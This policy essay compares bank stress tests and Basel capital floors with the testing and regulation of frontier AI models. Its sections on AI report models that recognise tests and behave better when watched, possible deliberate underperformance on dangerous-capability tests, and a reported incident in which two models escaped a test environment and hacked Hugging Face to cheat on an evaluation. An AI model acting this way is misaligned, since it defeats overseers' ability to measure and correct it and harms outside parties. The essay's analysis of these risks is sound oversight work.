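How deliberate training could distort a test depends on what the test measures. Developers want high scores in mathematics, but a high score for hacking may bring restrictions, so a developer would gain nothing by teaching the model the answers to a hacking test. It could instead train the model to fail or refuse the tasks in the test, leaving most of its hacking ability intact. If the test were for misaligned behaviour, the developer could train the model to behave well in the situations the test covers. None of this needs to be dishonest, since engineers who see a model fail a safety test will naturally try to fix the failure, and may fix only the cases in the test.

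Keeping the questions secret is hard because the tester has to give them to the model. The Fed can run its bank models on its own computers, but a tester who uses a developer's online service sends every question through the developer's systems. The developer could promise not to keep the questions, or the tester could run a copy of the model on government computers.

Commercial ties can also give a developer access to test material. In late 2024 the research institute Epoch AI launched FrontierMath, a set of very difficult and mostly unpublished mathematics problems. It later acknowledged that OpenAI had funded the work and had access to a large share of the problems and solutions, though not to a held-back set. OpenAI had agreed not to train on them, but outsiders could not verify this, so the held-back set offered better protection than the agreement.

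### Mistakes in a secret test

Keeping a test secret also hides its bad questions. In *Are We Done with MMLU?*, Gema and colleagues (2024) checked a test that developers had used for years to compare models' general knowledge. They estimated that about 6.5 per cent of its questions contained errors, such as a wrong official answer, and they found errors in 57 per cent of the virology questions they examined. They could find these errors only because the questions were public.

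A classified test of biological knowledge could contain just as many errors, and a very able model might then get a low score for giving correct answers. The independent research centres that the Federation of American Scientists would bring in could catch some of the errors, but the developer would also need a way to raise objections with the centres.

By Leitner and Williams's reasoning, tests for the most dangerous abilities should be more secret, since wrongly clearing a model that could help start an epidemic might do irreversible harm. But they assume that the regulator's stress-test model contains useful information. If a test is full of errors, secrecy only makes them harder to find, so the case for hiding the questions depends on someone competent having checked them.

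### Models that recognise a test

An AI model may notice that it is being tested and behave differently as a result. Bank stress tests do not have this problem, because although managers may prepare for them, being tested does not make a mortgage safer. The closest parallel is in the car industry, where Volkswagen admitted in 2015 that it had programmed diesel cars to recognise an emissions test and run more cleanly during it. Engineers had to write that program, but an AI model can learn to recognise tests without anybody intending it.

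*Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) found that leading models could distinguish tests from ordinary use much better than chance, though not as well as people. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen et al., 2025) found that models were less likely to act covertly against their instructions when they recognised a test. Developers have since replaced these models with more capable ones, which are probably at least as good at spotting tests.

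This matters most for tests of misaligned behaviour. If a model behaves better when it suspects a test, the measured rate of misbehaviour will be too low, and the tester may not know by how much. A model could also deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous ability, although success at a difficult attack would still show that it can carry out that attack. Secret questions help only a little, because a model can recognise an artificial situation it has never seen before.

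### Three designs for AI tests

Governments could make a test partly public by publishing the method but holding back the items (the individual questions, tasks or situations), by changing the items in every round, or by releasing them after use.

| Design | What it protects | What outsiders can check | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish the method, hold back the items | Developers can't train on the exact items | What the test measures, how testers mark it and where the threshold lies | Faulty items may go unnoticed |
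| Change the items each round | A leak from one round does little damage to the next | No more than before, unless testers also publish something | New items are expensive, and scores become harder to compare |
| Release the items afterwards | Developers see the items only after the result | The items, the answers and the marking | Testers can't safely publish some items |

Publishing the method would give developers much of what banks wanted from the Fed. Developers would know which abilities count, how much help the model gets and what score triggers a restriction, and they could object to any of these that seemed unreasonable. Testers could add a few sample items to show the standard. Developers could still train for the general type of task, but it is harder to do that without changing the ability itself. If training on the samples makes a model refuse one kind of attack, testers can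 check whether it also refuses related attacks that weren't in its training.

Changing the items guards against gradual leaks, which are likely if testers use the same set on dozens of models. It also prevents the kind of stagnation that ruined OFHEO's test, provided testers update the range of dangers covered as well as the wording. But new items make scores harder to compare. If one model scores 60 per cent this year and its successor scores 70 per cent next year, the successor may be better or the new items may be easier. Testers can find out by running the older model on the new items, as long as they still have access to it. They could also repeat a few secret items in every round.

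Releasing items after the test lets outsiders find errors like those Gema and colleagues found, but too late for the developer that has already received its result. A right to request a review would help, as it did for Morgan Stanley when it challenged its buffer in 2025. Testers would have to keep some items secret for much longer. They could publish a task that involves attacking real software once the software's owners had fixed the flaw, but questions about making a dangerous virus might never be safe to release. Cleared outside experts would have to check those.

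The designs work best in combination, as when examination boards publish a syllabus, set new papers every year and release the old ones. That seems a reasonable starting point for hacking tests. It suits tests of misaligned behaviour less well, because every released item gives future models another example of what a test looks like. For those tests, testers could instead publish the results and the method but release the situations only to trusted reviewers. They would also need records of how models behave in ordinary use, where models have fewer cues that they are being tested, and developers hold most of those records.

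## What follows a failed test

Kathryn Judge argues that officials who test a bank have a reason to be lenient unless money is ready to fill any gap they find. AI testers may also be tempted to be lenient, but their remedies are different, and several stop working once a model is in public use.

### The money behind the 2009 test

In February 2009, before regulators had any test results, the US Treasury promised capital to every tested bank that could not raise enough privately. It would buy preferred shares that paid a 9 per cent dividend and could convert into common equity. The terms were expensive enough that a bank would try other investors first.

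No bank used the programme. Of the ten banks with a shortfall, all but GMAC, a car lender, raised the money privately. GMAC got help from a separate Treasury fund for the car industry. The promise of government money was probably still useful, because investors could buy new shares in a weak bank without worrying that it would collapse before it had raised the rest.

Ireland shows the difference money can make within one country. Its two largest banks passed a lenient European test in July 2010, when the government had little money left to cover a failure. An international rescue that November totaled €85 billion, including up to €35 billion for the banks. With that money available, the Irish central bank could publish a €24 billion shortfall in March 2011 without leaving depositors to wonder who would cover it. The rescuers had also insisted on a tough test, so money was not the only change.

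### Objections to banks' capital plans

Once the crisis had passed, the Fed needed a consequence for failing the test that did not rely on public money. From 2011 it made the largest banks submit a capital plan each year, listing their planned dividends and share buy-backs. If the Fed objected, a bank generally could not increase these payments until it had an acceptable plan. This remedy cost little, because profits that a bank keeps add to its capital, and it was unlikely to frighten depositors.

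The Fed could object to a plan because the bank's projected capital fell too low, or because it distrusted how the bank had planned. In March 2014 it objected to five of 30 plans, and only one of the five banks, Zions, was short of capital. Citigroup's projected capital stayed above the minimum even after the payments it had proposed, which included a $6.4 billion buy-back and a rise in the quarterly dividend from 1 to 5 cents a share. The Fed objected because Citigroup could not reliably project revenue and losses for important parts of its global business, and because its own scenarios did not cover the full range of its risks. Supervisors had raised some of these problems before.

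Citigroup's shares fell by about 5 per cent the day after the Fed publicly rejected its capital plan, and its dividend stayed at 1 cent. Private criticism had not got the bank to fix its planning, but this public refusal, which cost shareholders money, led it to spend the following year doing so. The Fed accepted its new plan in March 2015.

Banks complained that they couldn't tell in advance what would satisfy the Fed. In 2017 the Fed stopped making these "qualitative" objections to smaller and simpler banks. It made its last one in 2018, to the plan of Deutsche Bank's American arm, and in 2019 it ended them for most of the remaining banks. The Fed reasoned that most large banks now planned well and that examiners could deal with remaining weaknesses in their normal work.

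Supervisors' normal work is mostly confidential and can be slow. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023, it had 31 unresolved supervisory findings, about three times as many as similar banks. Supervisors had not made its managers fix these problems. The bank was outside the stress test, so the Fed could not have objected to its capital plan under the old rules either.

### Automatic limits on dividends

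In 2020 the stress capital buffer replaced the remaining objections, those based on a bank's projected capital. A poor result now leads to a larger buffer, and a bank whose actual capital falls into its buffer faces automatic limits on dividends, buy-backs and discretionary bonuses. The limit depends on how much of the buffer is left:

| Share of the buffer remaining | Most the bank may pay out, as a share of recent profits |
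|---|---|
| More than 75% | 60% |
| More than 50%, up to 75% | 40% |
| More than 25%, up to 50% | 20% |
| 25% or less | Nothing |

Suppose a bank has a minimum ratio of 4.5 per cent and a buffer of 4 points, so it needs 8.5 per cent to avoid any limit on payouts. If its ratio drops to 7.3 per cent, it has 70 per cent of the buffer left (2.8 points) and may pay out at most 40 per cent of its recent profits.

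Banks can predict these limits, and no official has to decide whether to confront a powerful chief executive. But the formula depends only on the capital ratio, so a bank in Citigroup's position in 2014, with enough capital but a poor understanding of its own risks, would face no automatic limit. This matters for AI because much of what a tester might find, such as careless elicitation or a weak system for reporting incidents, will never appear in a score.

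### What a developer can do about a bad result

A bank that fails a stress test has a capital shortfall measured in dollars. It can issue shares, sell assets or keep its profits, and it doesn't need to know which loans will go bad, because capital absorbs losses on any of them. AI safeguards are much more specific. A filter that blocks questions about viruses will not stop an agent from lying about its work. A developer whose model fails a test has to find the fault, try to fix it and test again, and nobody can predict how long that will take.

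Delay is the easiest remedy before release. It gives engineers time to work on the model and other companies time to repair software that the model could attack. But delaying the public release does not stop the developer from testing the model or using it internally, so a ban on release would not have prevented an incident that occurred in July 2026. Two OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to cheat on an evaluation, according to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*.

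A developer can also restrict release to selected customers. This works fairly well against misuse, because criminals have to get past an identity check or steal somebody's account. It does less to prevent misaligned behaviour, since an agent that works for an honest hospital may still do something the hospital never asked for.

Adding safeguards is often quicker than changing the model. When the American government applied export controls to two Anthropic models in June 2026, the company responded by adding classifiers, programs that recognise and block particular kinds of request. CAISI, the American testing centre, stress-tested the new safeguards. CyberScoop reports that the classifiers targeted techniques described in a report by Amazon and, according to Anthropic, would block them 99.9 per cent of the time. Even at that rate, one in 1,000 attempts would get through, and the figure does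 not cover techniques that nobody has reported yet. Anthropic also expected the classifiers to flag more harmless requests for coding and debugging.

Retraining changes the model itself, but it takes longer and may correct only the cases in the test. It can also alter other behaviour, so testers need to examine the whole new version, including behaviour that passed the first time.

A developer can withdraw a model as long as it runs only on computers the developer controls. The June controls barred foreign nationals from using the models, inside or outside the United States. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everybody. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and users regained access the next day. The episode shows that a developer can shut down a widely used model almost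 at once, but every business that has built the model into its products then has to find a substitute.

None of these remedies can be relied on after the weights become public:

| Remedy | Before release | In use on the developer's systems | After the weights are public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay | Works, but does not prevent internal accidents | Too late | Too late |
| Restricted release | Works mainly against misuse | Possible, but existing users lose access | Fails, because anyone can copy the model |
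| Added safeguards | Work against known faults | Work, and reach all users at once | Users can remove them |
| Retraining | Possible, but needs new tests | Possible, if the developer replaces the old version | Old copies remain |
| Withdrawal | Not needed | Works quickly | Fails, because copies remain |

A tester therefore has much more reason to be strict about an open-weight model before its release, when every remedy is still available. The voluntary American framework does not cover open-weight models. Theft of a closed model's weights would create the same problem, except that the developer might not know about the theft.

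### The European Commission's powers

Most of these remedies need the developer's cooperation or a legal order. The European Commission has been able to issue such orders under the EU's AI Act since 2 August 2026. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) sets out the Commission's powers over providers of general-purpose models. The Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model and require access to it. It can then order a provider to reduce a risk, restrict the model in the EU, or withdraw or recall it. It can also fine providers up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, including for giving misleading answers or refusing access to a model.

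An order normally follows a "structured dialogue", in which the provider can offer commitments that the Commission then makes binding. As with the American capital plan, the company proposes the remedy and the authority decides whether it is good enough.

On 24 August the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, sent its first formal requests for information (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). More than 30 providers received one. Cornelißen notes that most went to companies that had not been in informal contact with the office, and that the Commission has not disclosed whether OpenAI or Anthropic got one. By 10 September the EU's cybersecurity agency was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The next day a Commission spokesman raised the possibility of recalling models "in extreme cases and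 where necessary".

Legal powers help only if the authority hears about problems. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face attack from a company blog post, according to Gao Ya's *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (2026), an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. A European order also applies only to the European market, so it could keep a model from customers in Paris while the developer went on using it in California.

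### Proposals in Congress

Members of Congress have proposed several versions of a federal law on AI developers. In June 2026, six House members from both parties published a discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have to publish a safety framework, including the thresholds they use to judge catastrophic risk, and would face penalties of up to $1 million a day for breaking the safety rules. For three years, the draft would also override state laws on developing AI models, and several safety groups opposed it for that reason.

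In July the same six members introduced the FRONTIER Act, which deals much more directly with what happens after a bad result. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows that the House sent the bill to committee on 23 July. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office explains that the largest developers would have to hire a licensed private verifier with access to unredacted records at any time. A verifier that found an "imminent catastrophic risk" would have to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The bill defines a catastrophe as at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds.

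The Secretary could then suspend or restrict the model's release, its development or its use inside the company. The powers over development and internal use would cover accidents like the Hugging Face attack. A provisional order would expire after 45 days. A final order would need a written finding and would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only with a new finding. Each order would have to state the conditions for lifting it, and the developer could demand a quick hearing and then go to court.

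Disobeying an order could cost up to $10 million per violation per day, compared with $1 million for most other breaches. The bill's top tier starts at annual revenue of $5 billion, or about $13.7 million a day. For a company of that size, the larger penalty would take nearly three-quarters of its daily revenue and the smaller one about 7 per cent. A much richer developer might treat the smaller penalty as a cost of doing business.

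*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarises a Reuters report on a separate bill that the Republican senators John Thune and Ted Cruz were negotiating with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. The draft would make developers design models with the aim of preventing catastrophe and let the government block unsafe ones, subject to challenge in federal court. The senators had not settled how far the blocking power should go or who should run the tests. The talks had stalled by 29 September, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026).

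Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, was not part of those talks and published her own framework on 7 October. Under it, NIST, the federal standards institute, would write safety standards, and government and private testers would examine models continuously. Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) reports that her staff had left enforcement for later discussion. That omission matters because a developer has little to fear from continuous testing if it can ignore the results.

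Another bill, from July, would let the Department of Homeland Security shut down AI systems capable of catastrophic harm, as Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems* reports. Campaigners want any law to go beyond emergencies. In a September letter to the Senate, Americans for Responsible Innovation and other organisations asked for binding government standards and compulsory independent audits (ARI, 2026).

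The proposals differ most in whether they provide a remedy:

| Law or proposal | Who tests | Power to restrict a model | Stage reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The Commission, or experts acting for it | Restriction, withdrawal or recall in the EU | Commission able to enforce it against model providers since August 2026 |
| FRONTIER Act | Licensed private verifiers | Emergency orders of 45 or 90 days | Sent to House committee in July 2026 |
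| Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar draft | In dispute | Yes, with a right to go to court | Talks stalled in September 2026 |
| Cantwell framework | Government and private testers | Undecided | Principles published in October 2026 |

### Three proposed regulators

By July 2026, the heads of three leading developers had each proposed a regulator. Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* compares the plans. All three wanted outsiders to test the most capable models before release, and each based his plan on an existing body.

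Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed a federal agency like the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), with the power to block releases from its first day. An aircraft maker cannot sell a new design that fails to satisfy the FAA. But the FAA lets manufacturers' employees do much of the certification work. Boeing staff did so for the 737 MAX, and two of those aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. An AI regulator with the power to block releases could still depend on the developer's judgement if it lacked experts.

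Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind preferred something like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that oversees American stockbrokers. The industry would fund the new body and the government would supervise it. Reviews would be voluntary at first and could later become a condition of selling a model. Such a body could probably start sooner and pay higher salaries than a government agency, but while reviews were voluntary it would have no way to act against a developer that ignored it.

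Banks pay for much of their own supervision, so industry funding alone is not a serious objection. The danger comes when a company can choose its supervisor. In 2007 Countrywide, then America's largest mortgage lender, moved to the Office of Thrift Supervision, which was funded by fees from the firms it oversaw and had a reputation for leniency. Congress abolished that office after the financial crisis. A single standards body would avoid competition among supervisors for firms to oversee. The FRONTIER Act might recreate that competition, because developers would choose among licensed verifiers, although the bill would require Congress's audit office to report every year on the verifiers' independence.

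Sam Altman of OpenAI suggested an international forum, led by the United States and modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. It would certify countries and companies, and those that refused could lose access to advanced models and to markets. This is the only one of the three plans designed mainly for dangers that cross borders. The penalty would be weakest against a country with good models of its own. Inspectors would also find it harder to detect copied model weights than missing uranium, because copying leaves the original in place.

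### Staff, money and independence

All of these plans need skilled staff, and bank supervisors have many more. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which oversees America's national banks, had roughly 3,500 employees in 2024 and spends more than $1 billion a year, nearly all of it from fees on banks. The European Central Bank spent about €650 million on supervision in 2023, which banks also paid for.

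The AI bodies are much smaller by comparison. Stan reports that the Commission's evaluation unit had 36 people when its new powers began. Britain's AISI said in 2025 that it had more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year. In 2024 Congress allowed up to $10 million to set up CAISI's predecessor.

Bank supervisors oversee thousands of firms, so the totals exaggerate the difference. The American test of 2009 is a fairer comparison. It involved more than 150 officials for 19 banks, or about eight per bank. The Commission's 36 evaluators are roughly one per provider that received an information request in August. They can focus on the few providers with the most capable models, but those models change several times a year.

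Inspection powers differ just as much. Examiners work inside the biggest American banks all year, read internal records and question staff, and lying to them is a crime. AISI and CAISI see only what developers agree to show them. The Commission can insist on access and punish a refusal, which makes it the closest of the three to a bank supervisor, though it doesn't yet have comparable experience.

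Independence varies even among bank supervisors. European law protects the ECB from political instructions, while the American president appoints the Comptroller of the Currency and can remove him. Supervisors with secure funding can still lose staff. In October 2025 the Fed announced that it would cut its supervision division in Washington from about 500 people to 350 by the end of 2026, although most of its examiners work for the regional Reserve Banks.

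The FRONTIER Act would give its new regulator less protection than most of these. The Secretary of Commerce would appoint the official in charge. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, an article on the discussion site LessWrong, points out that the bill creates the post in a single line of its definitions. That official would write the rules for frameworks and license the verifiers, while the Secretary would decide on emergency orders. Both would be close to an administration that has its own views about particular companies.

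### The case against a power to block

The first drawback of letting a regulator block a model is losing the good the model could have done. A model that can attack software can also help people defend it, and a delay holds up both uses. *Anthropic Suspends Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (ypyl, 2026), a summary of Anthropic's statement on the June controls, reports the company's view that the government had reacted to a narrow technique that exposed only minor, already known flaws. Anthropic warned that applying the same standard to everyone would essentially stop new releases. The company had an obvious interest in saying so, but no safeguard works every time, so a regulator that demanded perfection would never approve anything.

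A temporary block is worthwhile if *pH* is greater than *wD*, where *p* is the chance that the danger is real, *H* the harm that the block would prevent, *w* the number of weeks it lasts and *D* the weekly cost of delay. If delay costs £100 million a week, a 45-day order costs about £640 million. If the order would prevent £64 billion of harm, it is justified when *p* exceeds 1 per cent, or 2 per cent if it lasts 90 days.

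Nobody can estimate *p* or *H* with much confidence for a new model. Still, the calculation supports the FRONTIER Act's approach of allowing a short order on preliminary evidence and requiring a full written finding for a longer one. It also supports using the mildest remedy that would work. A regulator that can only ban a model or do nothing will hesitate to report a moderate fault, much as European supervisors hesitated in 2010.

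Political misuse is harder to guard against. An administration could block a model because it disliked the developer's politics, or threaten to do so to win some other concession. Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, explained the end of the June controls by writing that officials had worked to ensure the model's "alignment" with American interests (Fortune, 2026). A company cannot easily prove that it meets such a standard or tell in advance whether it will fail.

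Supporters of a statute can answer that the government blocked those models without one. Without a law, that improvised power would remain, with no time limit designed for AI and no duty to publish conditions for lifting an order. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary would have to justify an order at a hearing, and judges could overturn it. The bill would also make its procedure the only way for federal officials to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk.

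That is a good reply, but a provisional order could expire before a court ruled, and 45 days is a long time in a market where a leading model may be out of date within months. Officials could also avoid the procedure by giving a different reason for acting, such as foreign policy. An independent official with a fixed term would be a stronger protection than the bill now offers, because an administration would find it harder to start a case for political reasons.

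Axios also reports the fear that strict rules would entrench the largest companies, which already have the lawyers and security staff to comply. The FRONTIER Act reduces this danger by making verifiers compulsory only for developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion of AI spending over three years. Its emergency orders would apply to any developer, regardless of revenue, whose model used more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations in training. That is reasonable, since a small company's model can be just as dangerous, but a small company may have much less money to survive a 90-day suspension.

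## How the output floor limits internal models

Banks still use their internal models, but the output floor limits how far those models can reduce a bank's risk-weighted assets (RWA), whether or not a supervisor has found a mistake in them. By contrast, an official must conclude that something is wrong before objecting to a bank's capital plan or blocking the release of an AI model.

### The rule and an example

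A bank subject to the floor calculates its RWA twice. The first figure comes from the methods its supervisor has approved, usually internal models for some assets and the standardised approach for the rest. The second comes from the standardised approach alone. The bank must then use the larger of two numbers:

final RWA = max(RWA by approved methods, 72.5% × standardised RWA)

The Basel Committee's *Risk-based capital requirements* works through an invented bank:

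| | RWA by approved methods | Standardised RWA |
|---|---|---|
| Credit risk, asset class A | 45 | 80 |
| Credit risk, asset class B | 5 | 32 |
| Credit risk, asset class C (not modelled) | 12 | 12 |
| Market risk (losses on trading) | 2 | 4 |
| Operational risk (fraud, lawsuits and the like; not modelled) | 12 | 12 |
| Total | 76 | 140 |

The floor is 72.5 per cent of the bank's standardised risk-weighted assets of 140, or 101.5. That is more than the 76 its models produce, so the bank must use 101.5. At a capital requirement of 8 per cent, as Arnal and Lannoo calculate, it needs 8.12 of capital instead of 6.08, an increase of a third. Without models, it would need 11.2. If the bank has 10 of capital, its reported capital ratio drops from 13.2 to 9.9 per cent, although its loans and capital have not changed.

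The floor affects a bank only if its models reduce RWA by more than 27.5 per cent from the standardised figure. The invented bank's models reduce it by 46 per cent, so the floor does affect it.

The floor applies to total RWA, not to each line. In class B, the bank's model produces less than a sixth of the standardised figure. If the floor applied line by line, class A would rise to 58, class B to 23.2 and market risk to 2.9, and the total would be 108.1. Applying the floor to the total gives a figure 6.6 lower, because the lines without models already stand at 100 per cent of their standardised figures, and their excess over the floor percentage offsets shortfalls in other lines. A bank can therefore keep an implausibly low estimate in one portfolio if the rest of its RWA is high enough. The advantage is that the floor penalises a bank less for having one unusually safe portfolio.

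The Basel Committee agreed the output floor in December 2017 as part of a package of reforms. *Finalising Basel III* (2017) describes the package as complementing the Committee's first post-crisis reforms of 2010. Other parts of the package limited the models directly. Banks may no longer model the credit risk of shares they own. For loans to financial firms and to companies with more than €500 million in annual revenue, they may now estimate only the chance of default. The package also set minimum values for individual estimates, such as a default chance of 0.05 per cent for most loans.

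Basel II also included a floor, but tied it to the 1988 accord, and countries applied it inconsistently. The new floor uses a standardised approach that the Committee revised at the same time.

### How much banks' estimates differed

By 2013 supervisors suspected that banks with similar loans were reporting very different risk weights, but banks could reply that their customers were different. To rule out that explanation, the Basel Committee asked 32 large banking groups from 13 jurisdictions to estimate the risk of the same hypothetical portfolios of lending to governments, banks and companies. It then calculated how each bank's estimates would change a capital ratio of 10 per cent. According to Arnal and Lannoo, 22 of the 32 banks stayed within one percentage point of that benchmark. The others were up to two points away in either direction, so one bank could report 8 per cent and another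 12 on the same portfolio.

The Basel Committee's *Regulatory consistency of risk-weighted assets in the banking book* (2013) reports that banks largely agreed on which borrowers were riskier than others, but disagreed on the chance that a borrower would default and the share of the debt the bank would then lose. The models evidently contained real information about borrowers, but a capital requirement depends on the level of risk as well as the ranking. If one bank's estimates were all double another's, the two banks would rank borrowers identically but have different capital requirements.

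The estimates differed most for lending to governments. Governments rarely default, so a bank has few losses to estimate from, and two careful statisticians could reach quite different answers. The Committee also studied the actual loan books of more than 100 banks and found that most of the variation in their RWA came from real differences in what they owned, as Basel II intended.

In a later Committee study of lending to households and small firms, banks' average risk weights ranged from 5 to 80 per cent on residential mortgages and from 11 to 82 per cent on credit cards and similar revolving credit. The study used real portfolios, so some of the range reflects real differences in risk. Still, with a risk weight of 5 per cent and a capital requirement of 8 per cent, a bank holds 40 pence of capital against every £100 of mortgages.

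None of this shows that banks lowered their estimates on purpose, or even that the estimates were too low on average. The variation would look the same if half the banks were too cautious and half too optimistic. Finding out whether the estimates were generally too low or too high requires comparing them with what borrowers later did.

### Whether the models understated risk

Markus Behn, Rainer Haselmann and Vikrant Vig studied internal models at German banks in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, which first circulated as a working paper in 2014. German banks started using internal models to set capital requirements in 2007 and moved their loans to the new system one portfolio at a time. For several years, therefore, the same bank had some business loans whose capital requirement depended on its own estimate of default risk and others whose requirement did not.

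For loans covered by the models, the banks' estimated default probabilities were 0.5 to 1 percentage points lower than the default rates that followed. Such a gap is large for business loans. Under the Basel formula's usual settings for a company, a bank that estimates the probability of default at 0.5 per cent instead of 1 per cent cuts the loan's risk weight from about 92 to about 70 per cent and its capital requirement by about a quarter.

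The comparison within banks is stronger evidence than the gap alone, because the period included the financial crisis, when almost everybody underestimated defaults. Loans made under the models defaulted more often than the same banks' other loans, yet carried lower risk weights. The banks also charged higher interest on them, which suggests that their loan officers knew about the extra risk even though the regulatory estimates did not include it. In a later version of the study, published in 2022, the three economists found more underreporting at banks that had more to gain from it.

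American evidence fits this pattern. In *Banks' Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models* (2018), Matthew Plosser and João Santos compared the risk estimates of banks that had lent to the same company through the same syndicate. Banks that were short of capital tended to report lower risk than their partners. A shortage of data would explain why the estimates differed, but not why the banks with less capital tended to report lower risk.

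Unlike the Basel Committee's exercises, these studies link the direction of the error to the bank's interest. They don't show fraud, and they cover only loans to businesses. The German study also covers the models' early years, when supervisors had little experience checking them.

From 2016 to 2021 the European Central Bank (ECB) reviewed the internal models of the largest euro-area banks in its biggest supervisory project to that point. Arnal and Lannoo report that the review produced more than 5,000 findings and added about €275 billion to the banks' risk-weighted assets, or roughly 12 per cent on the models under review. The increase lowered the banks' capital ratios by about 0.7 percentage points.

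Correcting innocent mistakes should raise some banks' RWA and lower others', so a net increase of this size is further evidence that the errors mostly favoured the banks. It is weaker evidence than the German study because supervisors look hardest for estimates that are too low, and part of the increase may reflect extra caution where data were limited.

The review could also be an argument against a floor, because supervisors have less need for a crude limit on the total if they can find and correct the faults. But the review took five years, and Arnal and Lannoo point out that material differences between banks remained afterwards. Banks also revise their models, so supervisors have to keep reviewing them.

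A floor limits the damage from model faults that reviewers miss, but it does not correct errors that leave the result above the floor. If the invented bank's models produced RWA of 105 when the true risk called for 130, the bank would clear its floor of 101.5 and still have too little capital. The floor also does not make banks fully comparable, since two banks with standardised RWA of 140 can still report different figures, as long as each is at least 101.5.

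### Safe loans and standard weights

Banks' most common objection is that the floor penalises lenders whose loans really are safe. Under the 2017 standardised approach, an ordinary mortgage for 60 to 80 per cent of a house's value has a risk weight of 30 per cent. If a lender makes only these loans and its model gives them a weight of 10 per cent, the floor would raise that weight to 21.75 per cent. Its capital requirement on £100 of mortgages, leaving aside its other risks, would rise from 80 pence to £1.74. If its borrowers almost never default, it would have to hold more than twice the capital its risk seems to require, and might charge them more as a result.

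One reply is that nobody can be sure the loans are that safe. Mortgage losses can stay close to zero for decades and then rise sharply, as they did in Ireland, and a model fitted to data from the good decades will reflect few large losses. The floor also lets the lender go 27.5 per cent below the standardised figure. The objection still stands, though, because some lenders do have better borrowers. The floor treats a lender whose low estimate is well founded exactly like one whose low estimate is merely convenient, since the rule works without anybody having to tell them apart.

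Walker (2025), in *EU banks face €500bn RWAs surge from full output floor*, reports that the floor will increase banks' risk-weighted assets by an average of 8 per cent by 2033. At a capital requirement of 8 per cent, an extra €500 billion of risk-weighted assets would require €40 billion of capital. Banks would not have to raise all of that, because many already hold more capital than they need. According to Arnal and Lannoo, the European Banking Authority's monitoring finds only a small shortfall across the sector, though the floor affects banks that rely heavily on models more.

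The standard weights also contain errors, which the floor passes on. Government debt is the clearest case. The Basel rules let countries give their own government's local-currency bonds a weight of zero, and 72.5 per cent of zero is zero. An output floor would not have made a bank holding mostly Greek government bonds in 2010 any safer. A standard weight that is too low also gives every bank the same reason to buy the asset, as happened under the 1988 accord.

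A standard weight is public and the same for every bank, so any economist can compare it with actual losses and argue that it is wrong. An error in one bank's model may be visible only to that bank and its supervisor. But correcting an international standard takes years of negotiation. The Committee began work on the 2017 package soon after the crisis, and much of it was still not in force in the United States nine years after the agreement.

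### What the floor does to a bank's choices

Capital requirements also affect which loans a bank makes. The IIF, an international association of financial firms, argued during the negotiations in 2016 that capital measures should at least move in the same direction as risk. Banks use these measures to plan their business, price loans and choose which assets to hold, so a distorted measure can distort all of these decisions.

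For example, two companies without credit ratings might both have a standard risk weight of 100 per cent, while the bank's model gives the safer one 40 per cent and the riskier one 90 per cent. After funding costs and expected losses, a loan of 100 earns the bank 1 a year from the safer company and 2 from the riskier one.

| | Safer company | Riskier company |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly profit on a loan of 100 | 1 | 2 |
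| Capital needed if the models decide | 3.2 | 7.2 |
| Return on that capital | 31% | 28% |
| Capital needed if the floor decides | 5.8 | 5.8 |
| Return on that capital | 17% | 34% |

When the bank's models determine its capital requirement, the bank slightly prefers to lend to the safer company. Once the floor determines the requirement, every loan in the category needs the same amount of extra capital, and lending to the riskier company becomes twice as profitable. The riskier loan also needs less extra capital than it did under the models. This is a milder form of the 1988 accord's weakness, and probably the banks' strongest objection.

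The drift has a limit. Replacing a safe loan of 100 with a risky one adds 50 to the RWA from the models and nothing to the standardised figure. The invented bank in the Basel example has a gap of 25.5 between the two figures, so it could replace about 51 worth of loans before its models determined the requirement again. This limit holds only if the models measure the extra risk, which the German study gives reason to doubt.

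When the output floor sets a bank's capital requirement, the bank can't lower that requirement by measuring risk better, so it might let its models decay. It still needs good estimates to set interest rates and decide which borrowers to refuse. The floor also removes a reason to build a model that understates risk. Banks above the floor keep both incentives in full.

Some banks also say they must hold capital twice for the same weakness. A supervisor who distrusts a bank's model can demand extra capital from that bank alone, and the floor may then raise the bank's requirement for the same reason. Arnal and Lannoo accept that this can happen, but think supervisors should remove the overlap from their own demands and leave the floor unchanged.

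### The leverage ratio and a ban on models

A leverage ratio is a simpler backstop. It divides capital by total exposures without risk weights, so a bank can't improve it by changing a model or finding an asset with a generous standard weight. The Basel minimum of 3 per cent limits exposures to about 33 times capital. By comparison, Northern Rock's assets in 2007 were 58 times its common equity.

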